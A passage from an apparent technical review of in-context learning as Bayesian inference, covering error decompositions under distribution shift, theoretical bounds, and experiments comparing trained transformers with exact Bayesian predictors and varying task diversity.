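In the limiting case, a prompt has zero probability under the pretraining distribution, and training does not constrain the network's predictions on it. If one training coin always landed heads and the other always landed tails, any prompt containing both outcomes would have zero probability. The KL divergence from a fair coin to either training coin would be infinite, so Kleijn and van der Vaart's assumption would fail.

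### Splitting the error on new tasks

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate these sources of error. They compare a network with an oracle, a predictor that knows the task, on a deployment distribution that may differ from the training prior. Each draw from either distribution is a task paired with a number of examples. They divide the deployment distribution into a share λ that reweighting the training prior could produce and a share 1 − λ on pairs to which the prior gives probability zero. The network's excess log loss over the oracle is then

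coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

The formula requires finite losses, independent examples within each task, and, for every deployment task, a closest task in the prior's support.

Coverage is the average KL divergence from each deployment task to the closest task in the prior. It does not depend on the network and is zero if the prior contains every deployment task. For deployment on the 0.6 coin alone, it is 0.105 nats. The divergence compares only the distributions of the output given the input, so a shift in the inputs alone adds nothing to coverage.

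Hülskamp and colleagues evaluate the network's amortization error under the training prior, even when the network faces other tasks. It is the only error term that the pretraining objective targets. They found it small for networks they could compare with sampled posteriors, but a small value does not bound the errors outside the prior.

The context term is the exact Bayesian predictor's extra loss over the oracle, again averaged over the training prior. It equals the information the unknown task still carries about the next output once the examples are known. For the two coins, it starts at 0.19 nats and approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

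Transport corrects these averages for the different frequencies of tasks at deployment. It is the covariance, under the training prior, between a task's excess loss and the ratio of its deployment frequency to its training frequency. Suppose a network's excess loss is 0.02 nats on the 0.8 coin and 0.10 on the 0.2 coin, and the two coins are equally common in training, so the average is 0.06. If 90% of deployment sequences come from the 0.8 coin, the average falls to 0.028, so transport is −0.032. If 90% come from the 0.2 coin, the average rises to 0.092 and transport is +0.032. If the excess loss is the same on every task, transport is zero however much the frequencies change.

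The off-support term covers tasks that the prior cannot produce, along with context lengths outside the training range. It is the network's loss minus the loss of the closest task in the prior. This baseline is only the best single wrong task, and a network can beat it. On a long run from the 0.6 coin, where λ is zero, four possible predictions give these values in nats:

| Prediction for heads | Coverage | Off-support | Total excess loss |
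|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (exact Bayesian) | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | −0.085 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.451 | 0.556 |

When the network predicts perfectly, the coverage term is still positive, but the off-support term is negative and cancels it. The total can't fall below zero because no predictor has a lower expected loss than the oracle. If the task is in the prior and only the context length is new, the closest task is the true one, so the off-support term can't be negative.

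Hülskamp and colleagues interpret a negative off-support term as generalization beyond the prior and cite regression transformers trained on sufficiently diverse tasks. The coin example gives some reason for caution, because the exact posterior predictive can also have a negative term. Before the first toss, the predictive is 0.5, and the term for the 0.6 coin is −0.085. This happens because a mixture of two wrong coins can be closer to the truth than either coin alone. To show that a network differs from the Bayesian predictor, an experimenter has to compare their predictions directly.

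The same test tasks can fall under different terms, depending on the training prior. If a model trains on a finite list of regression vectors drawn from a Gaussian, new draws from that Gaussian are off-support. If it instead trains on a fresh Gaussian vector in every sequence, the coverage and off-support terms are zero even when the test Gaussian is ten times as wide, and the transport term accounts for all the error the shift adds.

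The decomposition is an identity and does not predict the size of any term. Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring coverage, transport and off-support error for prior-data fitted networks is an open problem. Theories that predict how much a shift increases error need further assumptions about the tasks or the network.

### Alignment between training and test tasks

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a simplified network on linear regression. The network uses linear attention, which omits the softmax. The k training task vectors come from a Gaussian with covariance C_train, and the test task vectors come from a Gaussian with covariance C_test. A covariance matrix describes how much the vectors vary in each direction, so training tasks may vary mostly along one set of directions and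 test tasks along another. Earlier theory for this network had assumed that training and test tasks came from the same distribution.

In the limit of high dimension d, the expected squared error on test tasks is

e_scalar + tr(C_test K)/d

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term and the matrix K depend on the test tasks only through their total variance, so the directions of the test tasks matter only through the product C_test K. K reflects how well the k training vectors, seen through noisy prompts of limited length, reveal the structure of C_train.

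Letey and colleagues offer tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d as a simpler analogue. In two dimensions, suppose the training variance is 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. If the test tasks have the same covariance, the measure is 1. If all their variance, 2 in total, lies along the stronger training direction, the measure falls to 0.67, and it rises to 2 if that variance lies along the weaker direction. The same amount of task variation therefore counts three times as much when it lies where training varied little.

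Simulations with 120 dimensions and 240 examples per prompt matched the full formula. As the number of distinct training tasks, k, grew, the error fell for test tasks well aligned with training, but for poorly aligned ones it could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. Letey and colleagues report that their alignment measure also predicts how well nonlinear transformers perform on linear regression, and that in the solvable model, training on the test distribution is not always optimal.

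The exact formula assumes that inputs have the same Gaussian distribution in training and testing, with equal variance in every direction, and that the dimension, prompt length, number of tasks and number of training sequences all go to infinity at fixed relative rates. It also assumes that every test task is linear, so the theory covers coefficient vectors with new directions and sizes but not quadratic test functions.

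### Heavy-tailed priors

A task can be inside the support and still be so improbable that inferring it takes a very long prompt. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound that expresses this for the exact Bayesian predictor. After T observations from a true task θ*, the expected per-observation divergence between the tasks in the posterior and the true task is at most

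[(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T)] × log(1/π(θ*)) + O(log T / T)

Here π is the prior density, and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines which Rényi divergence is used. The bound requires that π be positive and continuous, that the likelihoods change smoothly with the task, and that the tails of the data be controlled. Observations may depend on one another as long as these conditions hold. The factor log(1/π(θ*)) has the same role as log(1/p(z*)) in Zhang and colleagues' bound for discrete tasks.

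The tail of the prior therefore determines how quickly a Bayesian learner adapts to an unusual task. For example, two one-dimensional priors might both have mean 0 and variance 1, but one is a Gaussian and the other is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as a power of the distance rather than exponentially. At θ* = 10, log(1/π) is about 51 for the Gaussian and 9.7 for the t-distribution, so the leading term in the bound is about five times smaller for the t-distribution at the same prompt length.

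In a second theorem, Azizian and Hasan bound the difference between a network's training loss and its expected loss on fresh tasks from the prior. The bound gets worse as the prior has heavier tails (fewer finite moments) and as observations within a prompt depend more strongly on one another. It assumes a bounded, Lipschitz class of networks, meaning that a small change in the prompt changes the output by at most a proportional amount. A heavy-tailed prior thus makes an ideal learner more robust, but a real network needs more training tasks to approach that ideal.

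In their linear regression experiments, they trained transformers on priors with equal variance but different tails, then shifted the centre of the test tasks away from zero. When every training sequence had a fresh task, the lighter-tailed priors did best for small shifts and the heavier-tailed ones for large shifts. When there were few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage. The results support the predicted trade-off but don't test the constants in either bound.

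These results do not help with a task that has zero prior density. Azizian and Hasan give a refined version of the theorem for that case, and its error does not vanish as the prompt grows. This agrees with Berk's result and with the constant loss on the 0.6 coin.

### Bounds based on distance between tasks

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, measure the shift between training and test tasks by distance rather than by prior probability, so their bound applies even when the test tasks lie outside the prior's support. They treat each task as a distribution over input–output pairs and use the Wasserstein distance to compare tasks. They then define a lifted distance between the training and test distributions over tasks as the average Wasserstein distance between matched tasks, under the matching that minimizes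 that average.

For a fixed predictor f, the expected loss under training tasks P and test tasks Q differs by at most C × W(P, Q), where W is the lifted distance and C depends on how sharply the loss and the predictor can change. This assumes inputs and outputs in bounded, closed sets, a Lipschitz loss, and a predictor that is Lipschitz in both the query and the distribution of the examples. A second theorem covers a network trained on finitely many tasks and tested with k examples. Its excess loss has separate terms that shrink as the number of training tasks, the number of examples per training task, and k increase, plus a shift term proportional to W(P, Q) that more training data or a longer prompt cannot reduce.

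This measure is coarse, as the coin example shows. The distance between two coins is the difference in their heads probabilities. If the prior is split equally between 0.2 and 0.8, its distance from a single 0.6 coin is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3. Its distance from the 0.8 coin is also ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3, even though that coin is in the prior and a Bayesian predictor soon identifies it. The bound guarantees that performance can't collapse under a small shift, but it doesn't distinguish a missing task from a familiar one that has become more common.

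Its assumptions also leave out the number of examples, which Bayesian updating depends on. The predictor receives only the examples' proportions, so it must treat 6 heads in 10 tosses exactly like 60 in 100. For the two-coin Bayesian, the odds between the coins are 16 to one after the first run and a trillion to one after the second. As the number of tosses grows, the Bayesian's prediction also changes more abruptly around 50% heads, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every prompt length.

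### Unfamiliar instructions and composed tasks

An instruction can make a prompt impossible under the prior even when the task is familiar. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in coding data. If pretraining never paired an instruction with the intended task, the instruction has probability zero under that task, and applying Bayes' rule literally rules the task out whatever the examples show.

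Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the log-likelihood ratios between tasks extend smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, along a line in the space of word vectors. This is an added assumption about the model, because the pretraining distribution does not determine the extension. Under this assumption, an unfamiliar instruction used consistently adds a fixed penalty, while the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N, so the error of the extended Bayesian predictor falls exponentially with N. If every example has a different unfamiliar instruction, the penalty also grows with N, and more examples may not help.

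Under the same theory, more examples do not solve the problem for a task with zero prior probability, because the Bayesian predictor can only mix the predictions of tasks in the prior, however long the prompt is. Such a task can still be a sequence of K steps, each a function from pretraining, with the output of one step used as the input to the next. If the prompt shows the intermediate results of every example, a program can call the model once per step with only the examples for that step. The model then only has to infer a task in its prior on each call, rather than the whole task.

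Tong and colleagues assume that, at step k, the posterior predictive gives the correct result with probability at least 1 − βₖe^(−αₖN), for every intermediate result that can arise. The constant αₖ measures how strongly each example distinguishes the intended step from its rivals. The examples "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they do nothing to separate these two rules. The error on the whole task is then at most

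Σₖ [βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ]

where εₖ is the gap between the real model and the Bayesian predictor at step k. More examples reduce the first part but not necessarily the second. One step that the model identifies poorly or has learned badly can dominate the sum, and every additional step adds another source of error.

The theorem assumes a plan is given and does not cover how a model would find one. In an arithmetic test, Tong and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, on six-digit addition and used seven-digit addition as the composed task. One plan used operations they had trained the model on, including six-digit and one-digit addition. A second plan required seven-digit additions at intermediate steps, which the model could not do reliably, and this plan performed worse than asking for the answer directly.

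## Experiments comparing trained transformers with exact Bayesian predictors

An experimenter who chooses the prior can compute or sample the exact posterior predictive and measure how far a trained network is from it. In the experiments below, each training sequence uses a newly drawn task, and the main tests draw tasks from the same prior. These test tasks are new to the network but within the prior's support, so any excess loss over the exact predictor is amortization error.

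### Early comparisons

In 2021, Müller and colleagues compared trained transformers with Bayesian predictors for two kinds of prior over functions. The first was a Gaussian process, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The posterior predictive then has an exact formula if the covariances and the noise level are known. The second was a prior over the weights of a small neural network that generates the data (a Bayesian neural network). This prior has no such formula, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) as the reference, which samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability and averages their predictions.

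Hülskamp and colleagues point out that this sampled reference performed worse than the transformer. No network can beat the exact posterior predictive on average over the prior, so the sampler was too inaccurate to be used for measuring the gap. They add that the problems had few dimensions and short contexts, and that the released code covers only part of the experiments.

Linear regression became a common test after Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts of input–output pairs from one family of functions. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) reports that the transformer in that study predicted new outputs correctly after twenty examples of a linear function in twenty dimensions. It also appeared to match well-known algorithms on sparse linear functions and shallow neural networks, and beat the baselines on decision trees.

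Only one linear function generally fits twenty noiseless examples in twenty dimensions, so any method that fits the data gives the same answer. With fewer examples than dimensions, methods that fit the data can give different answers. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that in this case the transformer's predictions match those of the coefficient vector w with the smallest norm that fits the examples. This vector is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior centred on zero with equal variance in every direction, because the examples determine only the part of w that lies along their inputs and the rest keeps its prior mean of zero. In two dimensions, for example, every w whose coefficients sum to 2 fits the example x = (1, 1), y = 2, and both the smallest such vector and the posterior mean are (1, 1).

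### Mixtures of function families

Panwar and colleagues extended the test to priors that mix several families. In their clearest experiment, both families are noiseless linear functions in ten dimensions. Nine coefficients come from a standard Gaussian, while the first is always 3 in one family and −3 in the other. Each family generates half of the prompts. The exact posterior mean is

ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + β₂ŷ₂

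where ŷᵢ is the posterior mean under family i alone and βᵢ is that family's posterior probability.

Suppose the first entry of the first input is 1, the squares of the other nine sum to 9, and the target is 3. The target has variance 9 under both families, but its mean is 3 under one and −3 under the other. The likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the family with mean 3 has probability 0.88 and the posterior mean of the first coefficient is about 2.3. A learner that picked the likelier family and then solved the regression within it would use 3 for that coefficient.

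The 12-layer transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the mixture's posterior mean on prompts from either family. Panwar and colleagues also had the model make predictions at twenty new inputs after the same examples, then solved for the implied coefficients. At every prompt length, these were nearly identical to the exact posterior mean. This is stronger evidence that the model computes the posterior mean than a match in average error, and it counts against the idea that the model picks a family before solving the problem. Bai and colleagues (2023) had described such behaviour as selecting an algorithm in context. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart with long prompts, because one family then has nearly all the posterior probability.

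Other mixtures included sparse regression, neural networks and decision trees. Transformers trained on these mixtures did about as well as transformers trained on a single family, but this result doesn't show how close either came to an exact posterior.

Another experiment tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions, using sums of sines and cosines with frequencies up to 10. When training represented all frequencies equally, the transformer showed no preference for low ones. A second transformer was trained on an equal mixture of ten families with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, so frequency 1 occurred in every family and frequency 10 in only one. This transformer did prefer low frequencies, so the preference came from the prior.

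Panwar and colleagues limit their Bayesian claim to "high-capacity" transformers, informally meaning networks large enough for the task. This makes the claim hard to refute, because any network that misses the Bayesian prediction may be too small. It is more informative to measure how much a network's predictions differ from the Bayesian ones and where they differ.

### Where the remaining gap is

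Hülskamp and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Bayesian neural network prior and a much stronger sampler. The binary labels came from a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units and standard Gaussian weights. The researchers trained prior-data fitted networks on 3.2 million synthetic tables, using the architecture of TabICLv2, a recent model for tabular data. The reference for each test task combined 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Using more than about twelve chains brought no further improvement.

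This time the reference slightly outperformed the network, as an accurate reference should. The network deviated most from the reference at context sizes that were rare in pretraining. Tables had between 16 and 4,608 rows. When all sizes were equally likely, fewer than 2% of tables had under 100 rows, and the deviations were largest at small contexts. Under a log-uniform distribution, about a third had under 100 rows but only 12% had more than 2,304, and the deviations were largest at large contexts. This pattern is consistent with rare contexts contributing little to the training loss.

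The gap is small on average but larger on some inputs. The 10% of inputs with the largest KL divergence accounted for 60–66% of the total at 64 examples and over 80% at 1,024 or more. These inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. At 4,096 examples, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains on over a third of inputs after training on uniform table sizes, and on two thirds after training on log-uniform sizes. The network was still well calibrated overall, meaning its probabilities agreed on average with how often the outcomes occurred. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a network outputs the exact posterior predictive.

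Unfamiliar inputs widened the gap between the transformer and the exact Bayesian predictor, even when the task came from the prior. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, which leaves the exact predictor unchanged. The gap grew with the scale at every context size of 64 or more examples.

The sampler, the stronger reference, also became inaccurate in some cases. In a regression version with up to 4,096 examples, its predictions were too spread out on low-noise tasks at the largest contexts, and the network beat it. Part of the apparent narrowing of the gap in that experiment therefore came from the sampler getting worse.

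### Sources with shared structure

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) avoid sampling error in several cases by choosing sequential sources whose Bayesian predictor can be computed exactly. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly random biases, then tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The narrower prior gave the exact Bayesian predictor almost the same advantage, 2.290 bits. Both differences had a standard error of 0.015 bits.

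A harder source has 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of values, one with two possibilities and the other with eight. Each part of the pair follows its own Markov chain, in which the next value depends only on the current one. Every sequence has new transition probabilities and a new secret assignment of symbols to pairs. A learner that discovers the assignment has only 58 free transition probabilities to estimate, compared with 240 for one that treats the symbols as unrelated. The exact predictor averages over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss per token over a predictor that knows the source was as follows:

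| Predictor | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.0378 |
| Bayesian that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.1430 and 0.1335 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |

The two-layer transformers learned in context, but they did no better than a Bayesian predictor with a less informative prior. The eight-layer transformers did better, but they were also wider and had four times as much training data. The extra data alone doesn't explain their advantage, because giving a two-layer transformer four times as much only reduced its gap to the exact predictor from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Even the eight-layer transformers were 0.022–0.025 bits behind the exact predictor after 256 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that averaging over assignments is hardest to imitate at that point, when the evidence has narrowed the possibilities but not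 to a single one.

In another source, each of the 64 symbols has its own transition probabilities, but all of them are variations on one unknown base distribution. When a symbol first appears, the sequence contains no direct evidence about what follows it, but what followed other symbols gives some information about the base. In one such setting, the transformer's prediction after 64 tokens saved 0.793 bits compared with a uniform guess, and the exact predictor saved 0.799. In a control source with a known uniform base, other symbols provide no useful information, and a transformer trained on that source saved less than 0.0005 bits.

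Feder and Urbanke also measured how much token order helps prediction by training a matched transformer on shuffled sequences, which preserve symbol frequencies but hide which symbol follows which. In one setting, after 64 tokens of ordered test sequences, the transformer trained on the original order had a loss 0.263 bits per token lower than the one trained on shuffled sequences. The difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 0.262 bits. When tokens were independent, the transformer and Bayesian predictor that used order had slightly higher losses than their counterparts that ignored it.

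### Transformers and other architectures

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used three tasks to compare how well four kinds of network approximate the posterior predictive. In the first task, each sequence has a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, and the network has to spread its prediction evenly over the outputs not yet used. In the second, the network has to track the state of a five-state hidden Markov model. In the third, it has to look up a symbol's partner among pairs listed earlier, which tests retrieval rather than reasoning under uncertainty.

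The first two columns below give the average error in the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are:

| Network | Mapping (bits) | Hidden states (bits) | Lookup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba (recurrent, with input-dependent updates) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network on the whole context | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

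Agarwal and colleagues conclude that only transformers have every mechanism these tasks need, but the hidden-state results are a weak basis for ranking architectures. Mamba had half the transformer's error, and another transformer of almost the same size, tuned for the task, had an error of 0.000075 bits. The two transformers' errors differ by a factor of about 650, far more than the LSTM's differs from Mamba's. Xie and colleagues' LSTM was also more accurate than their transformers.

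The hidden-state task is also easier than learning an unknown task from examples. Each sequence begins with the hidden Markov model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to infer the current state but not the rule that generated the data.

Two distributions can have the same entropy but give different predictions, as the 0.2 and 0.8 coins do. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats on the hidden-state task and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this KL divergence implies an average total variation distance of at most 0.0074, so the two reported figures are inconsistent. On linear regression with three coefficients and six examples, the transformer's KL divergence from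 the exact predictor was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for the feedforward network. The transformer's approximation there is reasonable, but far less precise than in the headline result.

### Gradient descent and least squares as a rival description

Another way to explain the regression results is to identify the algorithm the network runs. Panwar et al. report that Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. (2022) showed that transformers with one attention layer learn to perform one step of gradient descent on the regression problem in the prompt. The coefficients w exist only in the network's activations.

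The connection comes from simple algebra. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step of size η on ½Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² gives w = ηΣᵢyᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

ηΣᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer without the softmax can compute this sum by weighting each target with the dot product of its input and the new input. Further layers can carry out further steps.

This description does not use a prior or posterior, but it can imply the same predictions as the Bayesian one. With a ridge penalty, gradient descent converges to ridge regression, which is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. For x = 1, y = 1 and λ = 0.25, steps of size 0.5 give coefficients of 0.5, 0.69 and 0.76, approaching the Bayesian answer of 0.8. Without a penalty or noise, gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest coefficient vector that fits the data, so Akyürek and colleagues' short-prompt result supports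 both descriptions equally.

Tests on tasks from the prior can still rule out particular algorithms. A single ridge regression can't explain the results for the two-family mixture, because its predictions are linear in the prompt's targets. The posterior mean is nonlinear in the targets, since they also affect β₁ and β₂. Averaging two regressions, weighted by how well each family fits, could explain the results, but that procedure is the Bayesian formula written as an algorithm.

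If two procedures agree on every prompt the prior can produce, they have the same loss, implied coefficients and response to additional examples on those prompts. No test of their outputs within the prior can distinguish them, however large it is. A test can also miss differences that are rare. If the procedures differ only on prompts with a total probability of one in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts drawn from the prior has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

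One step of gradient descent and ridge regression can make very different predictions on unusual prompts. When the inputs have unit variance and the n examples far outnumber the dimensions, one gradient step of size 1/n nearly reproduces ridge regression. If the inputs become three times as large, the same step gives coefficients about nine times too large, while ridge regression still recovers the right ones.

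Agarwal and colleagues observed a similar difference between two trained networks. They disabled attention in the top two layers of one hidden-state transformer and trained it on sequences of 20 observations. Its entropy error was 0.0016 bits at that length but 1.79 bits at 50 observations, where the full transformer's error was 0.029 bits.

A test outside the prior can't distinguish the two descriptions if they predict the same result there. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on 64 symbols that each stood for a pair under a fixed code, then changed the transition probabilities of one or both parts of the pair in the middle of a test sequence. The Bayesian predictor's extra loss should be twice as large when both parts change as when one does. With both changed, it should be 0.345 bits per token at 1,024 tokens, and the transformer's was 0.350. But as Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor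 that treats the two parts separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling.

In a more demanding test, the researchers scrambled the symbols so that two independent chains under the training code could no longer describe the source. In one setting, the exact predictor's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.309. The transformer had kept the assumption built into its prior. But a procedure that counted transitions separately for each part would make much the same error, and 1,024 tokens provide only about sixteen observations per symbol, too few for a learner without the pair assumption to estimate 64 next-symbol distributions well. Distinguishing Bayesian inference from separate counting requires a task outside the prior on which the two predict clearly different answers, and a prompt long enough to show which answer the network gives.

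## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

When every training sequence has a new task, the same predictor minimizes both the training loss and the loss on unseen tasks. With a finite list of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss, but the generalizing predictor does better on tasks missing from the list. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) regression vectors and measured which predictor each network came to resemble.

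### The memorizing predictor and ridge regression

The M listed vectors w₁, …, w_M come from an eight-dimensional standard Gaussian. Each training sequence has up to 16 examples with noise variance σ² = 0.25, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues call the memorizing predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its estimate of the coefficients is

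ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

where Sᵢ is the sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the examples so far. The generalizing predictor, ridge regression with λ = σ², makes no reference to the list. Before the first example, dMMSE returns the average of the listed vectors and ridge regression returns zero. After many examples, dMMSE settles on one listed vector, whereas ridge regression approaches the true vector even if it is not on the list.

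dMMSE and ridge regression differ a lot even when the list of training vectors is long. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors and a prompt of 15 examples, the examples provide about 15 nats of information about the vector under the Gaussian prior, and identifying one vector out of 32,768 takes only 10.4. On a training task, dMMSE therefore usually identifies the vector and has almost no error beyond the noise, while ridge regression has an excess squared error of about 0.3. On an unseen task, ridge regression does equally well, but the nearest listed vector is typically about 1 away from the true one, so dMMSE has an excess squared error of about 1.

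### The threshold

The base network was a transformer with GPT-2's architecture, 8 layers and an internal width of 128. It was trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, a total of 128 million sequences regardless of the number of training tasks. With 64 tasks, that was two million sequences per task, and with 2¹⁵ tasks it was about 3,900.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error was close to that of dMMSE, near the optimum on the training tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on unseen ones. With more tasks, its error approached that of ridge regression on both. The network then did far better than dMMSE on unseen tasks but worse on the training tasks, so its training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

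A network that falls short of dMMSE may need more data. To test this, Raventós and colleagues increased the batch size to 512 and then 1,024, and measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of dMMSE and ridge regression. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ tasks, more data moved the network towards dMMSE, as one would expect from the training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks and above, more data moved it towards ridge regression, although dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. The task-diversity threshold for this network therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

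The threshold is defined by the direction in which extra data moves the network, not by how well the network performs, so a network well below the threshold can already beat dMMSE on unseen tasks by a wide margin. Raventós and colleagues expect the gradual change in performance to become a sharp phase transition with unlimited data per task, but they are extrapolating from a fourfold increase in data.

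Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Three combinations of batch size and training length with the same total number of sequences also produced networks that behaved almost the same, so the amount of data per task seems to matter more than how training divides it into batches.

### Checks on the threshold

To test whether the networks above the threshold were undertrained, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller transformer with 4 layers and a width of 64, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They trained it for two million steps, four times as many as before, and the threshold didn't move. When trained on few tasks, the network first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards dMMSE. With more tasks, it turned back later. The time before the turn grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, so four times as many tasks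 would roughly double it. This pattern held up to 2¹⁰ tasks. Above that number, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, for longer than the pattern predicts.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, fell to zero by the end of these runs, which may have prevented a late change in behavior. The base network was not trained for that long, so there is only indirect evidence that its threshold would stay the same if it were.

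Another check used test vectors on a path between two training vectors, all rescaled to the average length of the two. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network matched dMMSE along the whole path and did much worse than ridge regression in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than dMMSE in the middle but still worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression even there.

Perhaps the network stores a blurred version of the list. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed vector in the prior with a small Gaussian centred on it and chose the width that gave the lowest error on unseen tasks. From 2¹³ tasks onwards, the transformer still outperformed this smoothed dMMSE. This rules out only one kind of blurring, which also makes the whole prior wider than the original Gaussian. Moving the centres towards zero as well could avoid the extra width. If they were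 moved all the way to zero, with a variance of 1 around them, the result would be ridge regression itself.

The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ when the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for Laplace tasks, so Raventós and colleagues approximated the optimal predictor with a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of new ones. The result suggests that the network adapts to the distribution the training tasks were drawn from rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

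They also averaged the weights of two small networks that started from the same initial weights, one trained on a finite list of tasks and the other on an unlimited supply. When the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network had nearly the same training loss as the two originals. With shorter lists, its loss was much higher. Networks trained on long lists therefore seem to learn a solution similar to the one learned from unlimited tasks.

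### Dimension, weight decay and model size

To find out how the threshold depends on dimension, Raventós and colleagues trained a larger network in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, with twice as many examples as dimensions and a constant signal-to-noise ratio. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ respectively, so it doubled whenever the dimension doubled. By contrast, the number of training tasks dMMSE needs to perform well on unseen tasks grows exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while dMMSE moved further from it as the dimension increased. Raventós and colleagues describe the threshold's growth as approximately linear, but three rough values don't determine its form very precisely.

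Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold number of tasks, but it also made networks above the threshold approximate ridge regression less accurately. Widening or deepening the small network raised its threshold, while widening the base network had no effect on its threshold. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity matters only up to a certain size.

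### What "non-Bayesian" means

The paper's title calls in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian". More exactly, the network's predictions depart from the posterior mean whose prior is the finite list of training tasks. Ridge regression is also a posterior mean, under the Gaussian prior, so the network's predictions may still be Bayesian. Researchers dispute whether "non-Bayesian" is a good description.

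The unseen tasks come from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, and the training list contains a lot of information about it. For example, the average of 2¹⁵ vectors estimates the mean of each coefficient to within about 0.006. The experiment therefore shows that the model generalizes from a sample of tasks to the distribution that produced the sample. It did not include tasks outside that distribution.

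### Image classification

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found a similar transition in image classification. They built their tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task has its own random linear transformation of the pixels and its own random relabelling of the ten digits. The transformer receives labelled images from one task and predicts the label of the next image.

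With few training tasks, the network classified images from those tasks correctly from the start and did not improve with examples. Each task transforms its images differently, so a single image can be enough to identify its task. This is not possible in the regression experiment, where the inputs have the same distribution in every task. With more training tasks, the network improved as it received examples, but only on the training tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose with examples only when there were at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks and the network was large enough.

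The networks in this last group could also learn from other kinds of images. The following table gives accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples, for a transformer trained only on transformed MNIST digits and for ordinary gradient descent, which updates a network's weights after every example. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
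| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |

Kirsch and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare the network with an exact Bayesian predictor. Their results show the point at which the network generalizes to unseen tasks, but not whether it could have reached a lower training loss by memorizing.

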